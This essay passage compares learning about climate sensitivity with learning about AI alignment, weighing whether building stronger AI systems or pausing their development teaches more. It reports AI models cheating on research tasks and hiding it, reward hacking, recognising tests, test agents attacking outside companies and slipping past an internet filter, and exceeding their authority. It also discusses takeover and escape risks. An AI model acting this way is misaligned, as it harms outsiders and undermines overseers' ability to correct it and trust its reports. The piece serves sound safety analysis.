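Suppose someone did propose emitting more carbon in order to learn. In these models the world emits about 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and the air holds about 800 billion. Raising emissions by a tenth for ten years would add 8 billion tonnes to the air, or 1%, even if oceans and plants absorbed none of it. At a sensitivity of 2.76°C, that would eventually warm the planet by 0.04°C. With warming already at 1.2°C, each later reading would be about 7% more informative.

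Better instruments would achieve more. In *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, Hwang, Tol and Hofkes let the planner pay for weather stations, ships and buoys as well as choose a carbon tax. They call this active learning, though it is closer to learning by testing, because the measurements expose nobody to extra warming. In their calibration, measurement error accounts for 36% of the year-to-year noise in the temperature record. Doubling the observing network, which they value at $950 million, would halve that part and make each reading 22% more informative. Their planner invests far more in observation than the world does now, learns faster, and can set a lower carbon tax because she is better informed.

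We would learn more about how sensitive the climate is by emitting more, but that is almost no reason to do so, because the extra emissions would add so little to the evidence we will get anyway.

Tipping points make the experiment more dangerous. If the threshold for an irreversible change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, were equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 3°C of warming, the extra 0.04°C would add 1.3 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Knowing the climate's sensitivity more precisely might not help the planner locate that threshold. In a model by Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, she learns only that the temperatures she has already reached are safe. Kelly and Tan leave tipping points out. They accept that including them would make the planner more cautious and reduce what she gains from learning, since she might be unable to correct an early mistake.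 They add that she could still learn in time if the process behind a tipping point can be observed beforehand, as when scientists measure how much more sunlight the sea absorbs as its ice retreats.

A planner who wants clearer evidence can also get it by cutting emissions. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even sceptics who suspect that warming has natural causes have reason to do this. A sharp cut would make greenhouse gas concentrations depart from their long upward trend, which would help separate their effect from that of everything else that has changed over the same period. A cut would also be much easier to undo than an increase. If it turned out to be unnecessary, emissions could rise again within a few years, but in Kelly and Tan's model half of any extra carbon is still in the air after 83 years.

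## What has been learned about AI alignment by building stronger systems, and without building them

Scientists learned most of what they know about the climate's sensitivity without anyone emitting carbon for that purpose. Many AI researchers think their own field is different. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and these researchers think people can learn how to align powerful systems only by building them, because the problems that matter don't show up in weaker ones. If they are right, halting development would also halt the learning, but if they are wrong, developers are taking risks for evidence they could get more safely.

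### The case for learning by building

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI development, opponents of a pause argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers need a feedback loop in which they observe what the system does and correct it. During a pause, engineers could have tested ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which these opponents thought developers could already align fairly well. The opponents also pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and produced theories that were of little use for later systems.

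In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. Investigators find metal fatigue in an engine, regulators require inspections, and engineers move on to the next cause. He doubts that researchers would find anything deep about alignment "without actually being in contact with the systems". He expects that if somebody invented a flying saucer, engineers would stop it from crashing by testing it and fixing particular faults, and he doesn't think they could start before it existed.

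AI companies make a similar case for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, and correcting the problems that users reveal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the only way he knew to solve alignment was to iterate, learn early and limit the number of "one-shot-to-get-it-right scenarios". Companies also want their safety researchers to work on frontier models, the most capable ones available, partly because those models can do some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help to develop their successors, and asks whether they could speed up alignment research too.

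All of this assumes that each system is only modestly stronger than the one before. The opponents of a pause accepted that a sudden jump in capability would break the feedback loop, because developers would have too little time to notice and correct faults.

### The case against relying on it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued the contrary in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Developers train enormous networks without understanding how they work, and he thinks they have poor prospects of aligning anything smarter than people until they do. He would look for researchers who can predict a system's odd failures before seeing them, or write by hand a small program that does part of what a network has learned. Without that kind of science, a regulator choosing among teams that each offer a different reassuring result has no good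 way to tell which results matter.

Soares and Decker agree that alignment research is hard to separate from research that makes systems more capable. Decker infers that a capable system will be an aligned one. Soares expects the danger to come first, because he thinks anyone who figures out how a system works will learn how to make it more powerful before learning how to direct it.

Soares also doubts that laboratory tests can settle the question. He imagines a town that tries out Bob as a mock dictator before the country gives him real power. Bob behaves well, but he knows the townspeople can still throw him out. To predict how he would behave with an army, they would need a theory of Bob, and they would first rely on it when it mattered most.

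Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, explained the argument about irreversibility in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers who fail to make a more capable system get a weak model, notice sooner or later, and try again. But if they fail badly enough at aligning a very powerful system, it takes over and nobody gets to try again. He supposes, for illustration, that each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. A company would then need 6.25 attempts on average to produce five successful generations of more capable systems, so the failures would only delay it. Its chance of getting through five generations without an alignment failure would be 0.8⁵, or 33%.

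Because current models provide some evidence, Irving doesn't claim that people get exactly one attempt. But he expects that once systems surpass the people supervising them, developers will no longer be able to judge the work they are rewarding. Reed, who interviewed him, describes this in his summary as the point where existing experiments stop being informative.

Correcting an AI model can also make its faults harder to detect, which doesn't happen when engineers inspect an aircraft for metal fatigue. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer who counted only the cases she caught would then think her correction had worked.

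### Three claims in one

People who say that researchers can learn about alignment only by building may mean that stronger models must exist, that the public must use them, or only that researchers need time to work on real models. If researchers need a stronger model, a company can train one and keep it in the laboratory. If they need evidence from public use, the company has to release the model. If they just need time, they can work on the models they already have, and the argument gives them no reason to build another.

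Decker's phrase about contact with the systems fits all three. He was criticising *AI 2040*, a plan that includes a slowdown for alignment research. A reader commented on his essay that the plan would slow development only once quite capable systems existed, and that researchers would then study those systems and use them as assistants. Decker's objection is a good one against theorising about machines nobody has built, but it is much weaker against studying existing ones.

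A reader of Soares's essay raised the Wright brothers as a similar example. They built gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong, compiled their own, and solved the problem of steering once their gliders flew well enough for them to work on it. They had to test real machines to learn to steer, but those machines had no engines and didn't need to carry passengers.

Irving describes three ways to get evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Companies mostly train models as close to the future ones as they can, which requires building stronger systems. Researchers can also work without stronger systems, by designing a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to meet later or by modeling it mathematically.

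One of the obstacles Irving worries about most came from an experiment without any AI. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know them. The hope was that honest debaters would win, so that people could one day judge the work of cleverer machines by having the machines argue. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules, but then found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Irving says researchers still have no good solution. Today's models lose track of the argument after a couple of turns of debate, so building them has not yet properly tested the problem.

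### What recent findings required

The findings of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often researchers needed a stronger model or a public release.

Researchers can study misalignment without building new models by making an existing model misaligned on purpose, much as medical researchers study a disease in mice. Irving's main example is emergent misalignment, which Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained existing models to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, and some praised dictators. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security class. Irving adds that OpenAI has since found good behaviour spreading in a similar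 way, and that some of this research used only small open models.

Work on what happens inside models is similar. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activity inside the model affects what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. They compare the resulting set of concepts to the part of human thought that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) reports that the set had all five properties the researchers were looking for.

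The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these concepts in a band of the network's middle layers. They exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team, which added findings partly in response. These findings came from better questions about the same kind of system. The method might help developers notice concepts that are active in a model but missing from its answer, though most of a model's processing does not involve these concepts.

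Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a strong model as the researcher and mostly weak ones as the subjects. They chose ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The experimenters barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any method that clearly damaged the subject's general abilities.

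They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing the score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If luck gave the scores a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was. But luck can't explain why the leading method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

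So a strong model was useful for doing the research, but the models being studied could be small. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run by five agents cost at most $960 in model time, less than the $1,200 that one person earned for eight hours. Researchers with strong assistants can therefore run many more experiments a month with existing models than they could a few years ago.

The study also contains a good example of the feedback loop that defenders of building have in mind. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude sometimes cheats when it does research, so the team had a second model check every attempt. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The original failure did no lasting harm, and people were able to use the lesson.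 (The checker can only count the cheating it recognises, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.)

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full procedure. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet 5, because it had selected its data using results from the same kind of audit. Anthropic had already built both models and could repeat the experiment with any earlier pair.

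The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 are better evidence that stronger systems can reveal something new. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Earlier testing had evidently not prepared OpenAI for so many agents acting together beyond the limits of an evaluation. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or seek full control.

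Much weaker agents probably could not have provided this evidence, but it came from a test, so the stronger agents didn't have to be in public use. OpenAI had meant to learn by testing, but the test exposed an outside company to harm, which made it a case of learning by acting. A better-isolated test might have revealed the same tendency safely. In its own experiments on a related problem, Anthropic found that teams of agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

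The clearest example of learning from wide deployment is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the way developers measure success. Irving notes that companies have tried hard to remove it and that it still occurs in models the public uses. Developers can measure reward hacking in the laboratory, but they had to release models to find out that their fixes weren't good enough in public use.

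| Finding | Did it need a stronger model than researchers already had? | Did the public have to use the model? | Was time with existing models enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one kind of bad behaviour can spread to others | No | No | Yes |
| Researchers can identify concepts a model is ready to put into words | No | No | Yes, with access to the model's internals |
| AI agents can find fixes for ten known failures | Perhaps as the researcher, but not as the subject | No | Yes, once strong assistants exist |
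| A model can help align a slightly stronger one | No | No | Yes |
| Agents under test can act together against outsiders | Probably | No | Perhaps, if the test had been better isolated |
| Reward hacking survives companies' attempts to remove it | No | Yes | Only in part |

Defenders of building can fairly point out that researchers had these models to study only because companies had built them. Evans and colleagues could not have retrained GPT-4o if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-3. Past building was necessary for these lessons, but the next lesson may not require a new model, because researchers may still have much to learn from the present ones. The table can't show how much, since nobody can list the findings that only a future system would provide.

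### Whether the lessons carry over

A fix helps with future systems only if it also works on models stronger than the one it was developed on. Chen and colleagues tried their selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the gains persisted. Testing broadly mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, as they would have to in a commercial model. People could still judge even the larger models' answers, so the result provides little evidence about the shift that concerns Irving.

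He has seen a model's good behaviour fail to carry over from one task to another. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that developers had trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models generalise better, and he accepts that they may keep improving, but he doesn't think developers should count on it.

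Further successes with weak systems may not settle whether good behaviour carries over to every later system or fails once people can no longer check a system's work, because researchers would see those successes in either case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, describes how this could mislead developers who leave alignment research to AI agents. Even if no agent sabotages the work, the research may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then go on to the next system, wrongly confident that it was aligned. Finding no solution would be safer, because the developers would know they had failed.

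One reply from defenders of building is that if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, a lesson from one system has to hold only for a slightly stronger one before developers can check it again. Irving answers that a small step can still cross an important threshold. During the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a version that seemed superhuman when it played against copies of itself lost badly to a person. The developers were able to adjust it and carry on because they had lost only a game.

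The better reply is that researchers can deliberately look for the shift. Anthropic's automated researchers first studied how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which resembles people supervising a system smarter than they are. If a method fails there, developers have a reason to distrust it before anyone's safety depends on it. Chen and colleagues also suggest using past generations of models to train a forecaster to predict each generation's failures from what people knew about the previous one. Economists tested Wright's law similarly, by making forecasts from past dates and checking them against what followed. A good forecasting record would be evidence that lessons carry over between ordinary generations, but not that they would still apply at the first step beyond human supervision. Researchers could do both kinds of work with existing models.

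### When systems recognise tests

Test results become less reliable as AI systems get better at recognising tests, because a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that the best model they studied, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, would rate the test transcript as more likely to come from a test 83% of the time.

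Developers can reply that they don't have to rely on test behaviour alone. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model being tested more likely to recognise a test. Research on models' internals may provide a check that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Developers can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. This comparison requires people to use the system, which is an argument for deployment. But a release to a limited group would supply much of the same evidence while exposing fewer people.

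## Judging what a pause in AI development would teach

How much researchers can learn during a pause in AI development depends on which work stops. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Researchers could have kept studying GPT-4 during that pause, and the public could have kept using it. If governments had instead banned all work on AI for six months, researchers would have learned little.

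In the earlier example of irreversible adoption, waiting was the best choice only if it had more than a 37% chance of revealing the harm. A pause can have such a chance only if somebody is looking for the harm and has suitable systems to study.

### What each kind of pause leaves open

A halt to all work on AI would stop both training and experiments on models. Theorists could keep thinking, and users of released models would still report faults, but nobody could run experiments to explain those faults or test fixes.

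A halt to training stronger models would allow much more learning. Researchers could still experiment on every existing model and collect evidence from public use. Most of the alignment findings of 2025 and 2026 required only such experiments and evidence, although people who think building stronger models is necessary for learning would say that the most important faults have yet to appear.

A company can also finish a model and delay its release. Its researchers can then test the strongest system there is, but they don't find out what happens when millions of people use it.

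| What stops | Evidence that can still arrive | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| All training and experiments | Theory, old records, reports from users of released models | The result of any new experiment |
| Training of stronger models | Experiments on existing models, and their continued use | Faults that only stronger models have |
| Release of a finished model | Experiments on that model | The effects of its wide use |

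In the last kind of pause, the new system already exists and could harm outsiders during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The other kinds avoid this risk.

### The case for a late, short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want somebody to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Delay gives safety researchers time to lower the chance that the launch kills everyone. But people keep dying of other causes in the meantime, and he assumes a successful launch would prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it.

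Let p be the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and r the rate at which safety work lowers it. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁

The right-hand side is the fall in the death rate that people give up by waiting. On the left, p × r is the reduction in risk they get in return, and p × m₀ accounts for people who die during the delay but whom a failed launch would have killed anyway.

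The faster researchers learn, the lower the risk at which a planner should stop waiting. If risk falls by 2% a year, she should launch at any risk below 54%, because she learns too little by waiting to justify the deaths during the delay. If it falls by 10% a year, she should launch when it reaches 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, she should wait until it is down to 3%.

Bostrom then lets the speed of learning vary over time. He expects moderate progress before the decisive system exists, because researchers can study only its forerunners. Once it exists, they can study the system itself, test how it fails and perhaps use it as an assistant. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Once the easier problems are solved, he expects progress to return to its earlier speed for several years and then become very slow.

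The table applies the simple formula to invented rates, for a system that starts with a 40% risk.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 3 months | 90% | 22% | 1% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 50% | 11% | 3% |
| Moderate progress | Several years | 10% | Launch before this stage | 19% |

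The planner should pause for 15 months and then launch at a risk of 11%. She should also try to get the system sooner. If researchers learn at the moderate rate before it exists, an extra year at that stage would lower the final risk only from 11% to 10%, which isn't enough to justify the delay. The model thus leads to Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His own calculations also discount the future, allow for a better quality of life after the launch, and assume some aversion to risk. For a wide range of starting risks, he finds that a pause of months or a few years is best.

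### Launching on evidence instead of a date

So far the planner has known how risky the system is. In an extension, Bostrom supposes that she doesn't know, and that the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment.

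By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, it then falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The planner therefore does better to follow a rule than a fixed launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits depend on evidence in a similar way. Bostrom finds that testing always helps, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch, provided the people in charge respond to the results.

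These tests can identify a terrible system but can't show that a system is very safe. Suppose the planner wants to know whether a system began with a risk of 10% or 20%. Even an endless run of passes would favour the lower figure by less than two to one, because the risk keeps falling and a system that began at either figure would pass most of the later tests.

The extension also assumes that dangerous systems fail in proportion to their danger. If half of the failures stayed hidden, passing the first test would lower the estimated risk only to 34%. A system that always recognised tests and behaved well in them would pass however dangerous it was, so the planner would learn nothing from a pass.

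### How much depends on the burst

Both parts of Bostrom's advice, to develop quickly and then to pause briefly, depend on the burst, though the value of an evidence-based rule does not. If safety work instead lowers risk by 10% a year throughout, a planner starting from 40% risk should wait just over seven years. Waiting before the system exists works as well for her as waiting afterwards, so she has no reason to hurry to build it. If the rate is only 2% a year, she shouldn't pause at all.

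Bostrom infers the burst of progress from what researchers could do with the real system, and has no measurements of it. The argument is plausible, since researchers had little success with alignment before they had general-purpose AI to study. But they now have strong precursors to the decisive system, and may make many of the easy discoveries on those before that system arrives. If models learn to hide their cheating instead of stopping, researchers could also mistake progress on visible faults for progress on all faults.

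His model also puts the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch. He tries a version in which the death rate doubles once the system exists, and the best pause becomes somewhat shorter. But in that version the planner can't reduce the danger by postponing the system itself. If a powerful system could escape while researchers were studying it, the planner would have a reason to delay building it that his advice leaves out.

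In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model includes only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers take future generations seriously. Häggström also thinks that most people would reject the gamble if asked, and that nobody should take it without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a question Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

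Bostrom partly answers this in the paper, saying that he is leaving future generations for later work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström anticipates this defence and rejects it, arguing that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. His objection is to how far the risk should fall before a launch, and he doesn't dispute the burst. The acceptable level of risk can affect the length of a pause as much as the speed of learning does. In the example, a planner who insisted on reducing the risk to 1% would have to wait another 23 years after the first 15 months, even if moderate progress continued throughout.

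### Spreading the work over a decade

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite approach, which it calls Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't expect anyone to prevent superintelligence altogether but wants the world to be ready for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the plan in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Companies would keep improving their systems, but at a more ordinary pace, and would publish how they train them. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI that outperforms the best human experts, and they could stay there indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The public would use the systems throughout, so society would learn from wide use as well as from research.

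Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be too short because some failures may stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. A misaligned system that understood its situation could conceal its aims, so developers can't rely on running tests and fixing whatever goes wrong. He also expects methods to change several times on the way to superintelligence. Delays would add up because, after some of these changes, developers would have to stop, reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design.

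Open research would let outsiders check a company's claim that its system is safe, and notice when the company was doing something dangerous. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses this hope: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But publication helps only with faults that somebody can recognise, so it wouldn't reveal a system's concealed aim unless researchers had a method for finding one.

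Plan A also includes a burst. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a huge number of fast, expert-level AI researchers might do it in a few years, but only if they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. An AI Futures Project author, replying to a reader, agreed that it might be very hard to make AI systems competent enough for the philosophical part of this work, and wished the group had thought about the problem more carefully.

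Bostrom and Kokotajlo both expect AI to speed up safety research, but they would have researchers study different systems during a pause. Bostrom would have them study the decisive system itself, which would make their results directly relevant but expose them to its dangers. Under Plan A, researchers would spend years studying weaker systems, and what they learned would then have to hold for superintelligence.

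### How the pacing models represent learning

In autumn 2026 the economist Li Gan published several models of slower AI development. They follow a company from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses them as a scenario, so every risk figure that follows is illustrative. (Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give median risks of 5 to 10%.)

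Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, that protects every later model:

hazard = [danger of running the present model + danger of advancing to a stronger one] × e^(−S)

A pause in capability research removes the second danger while it lasts. The first danger continues but shrinks as researchers learn. If they learn nothing, the pause only adds months of exposure to the first danger.

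S grows faster when a larger share of the company's compute (its chips and data centres) goes to safety research. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share, which is normally 5%. The table applies his formula to 12-month pauses.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Later hazard removed |
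|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 times normal | 40% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | Normal | 64% |
| Safety research also gets the 50% normally used to build stronger models | 2.2 times normal | 89% |
| All of it goes to safety research | 2.7 times normal | 94% |

People can thus learn very different amounts from pauses of the same length. Even the first row is optimistic for a halt to all work, because it assumes that people keep learning from deployed models.

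Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan infers it from another AI Futures Project judgment, that strict risk limits would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He represents those limits as a 12-month pause at the start, in which the company's compute stops growing but safety research continues at its normal rate. To match the judgment, total hazard over the whole period has to fall from 1.39 to 0.51. Waiting contributes 0.02, so a year's learning must multiply the rest by 0.36, removing 8.3% of what remains each month. The model's results are therefore not evidence that a year's pause would teach this much, because Gan assumed it would when he set the learning rate.

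Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same estimate and stresses that a pause in capability research doesn't freeze all research. But how much a pause delays development depends heavily on whether compute stops growing too. Suppose the company pauses for a year while its compute keeps doubling every six months. It resumes with four times as much compute and, in Gan's model, develops twice as fast. Work that would have taken 18 months without the pause then takes about 11. The year's pause has added just over five months, and researchers have less time to study each new model. The company could avoid this by restarting with an eighth of its compute in capability research instead of half.

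Gan's model also gives a different answer from Bostrom's about when to pause. In the scenario, a one-year pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety works best at the start, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The start is still the best time if stronger models gradually make safety research three times as productive. A later pause is clearly better only if half of what researchers learn early on also becomes obsolete. The best date is then about nine months in, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

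The answers differ partly because Gan's company is in danger throughout development, while Bostrom's planner faces the danger at launch. The models also assume different gains from studying the later system, with learning becoming about 22 times as fast in Bostrom's example of a burst and three times as fast in Gan's calculation. Someone choosing between an early and a late pause would need evidence about when the danger occurs and how much faster learning becomes, and neither model provides it.

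A company may also be able to learn more without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety research without delaying any new capability. In the paper's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Safety researchers who mainly lack compute may need a larger share of the chips more than they need a pause, but extra chips will help much less if they mainly lack time to think and run long experiments.

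### What the pauses of 2026 produced

Companies halted some of their own work in 2026, which provides a little evidence of what short pauses produce. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

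On 26 August METR published its investigation of the attack. It found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. This is useful evidence of how agents behave, but the investigators got it from an attack that had already happened. The pause may have given OpenAI's staff time to act on the findings, but that doesn't mean METR needed the pause to reach them.

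Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Fixing the configuration protects outsiders but doesn't show how the models would behave the next time a test had a gap.

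OpenAI's second halt was broader, and reports differ on what prompted it. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own account, linked it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. The halt lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which fits a start on 20 September.

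During those days OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. This protected outsiders but ruled out the most direct experiment, which was to run the same agent in a better-sealed environment and see whether it tried to get out again. Staff could still study their records and repair the filter.

A repaired filter improves security by making escape harder for any agent, whatever its goals, and a company may be right to stop work until the repair is in place. Alignment knowledge would help developers predict or change what the agent tries to do when no filter is there. No published alignment result clearly depended on any of the three pauses. But the pauses were short and the companies had urgent repairs to make, so this is weak evidence about what a longer pause planned around research would teach.

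The autumn's clearest finding about model behaviour came from testing a finished model. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

### Questions for a proposed pause

Suppose a company proposes to stop training stronger models for three months because its agents sometimes exceed their authority. The first question is what it will study during that time, and "safety" is too vague an answer. It might study whether the agents misunderstand their instructions, or understand them but break them because training rewarded results regardless of how the agents got them. The two explanations need different fixes, so an experiment that separated them could change what the company does next.

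The company should also say which systems it will use. Its present agents are enough to study a fault they already have. Including two or three older models would let researchers develop a fix on one generation and check whether it still works on the next. If the company says that only a future model can answer its question, a halt to training will prevent it from finding out, so it should explain how it could build and test that model without exposing anyone else to risk, or what it hopes to learn in the meantime.

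The developer should then name the result that would end the pause. It might resume when it is confident that agents exceed their authority in fewer than one run in 1,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 varied runs without a violation, and the result means little if the agents can tell they are being tested. The target must be measurable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments might cap each company's existential risk at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Meeting such a cap could end a pause only if the assessors could credibly tell 1% from 5%.

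The company also needs to decide beforehand what it will do if the agents fail, or if three months of work leave the answer unclear. It could extend the pause, try another training method or abandon the design. If it would resume on the same date with the same plan whatever the results, the experiments have no value for that decision, and the company could have run them without pausing.
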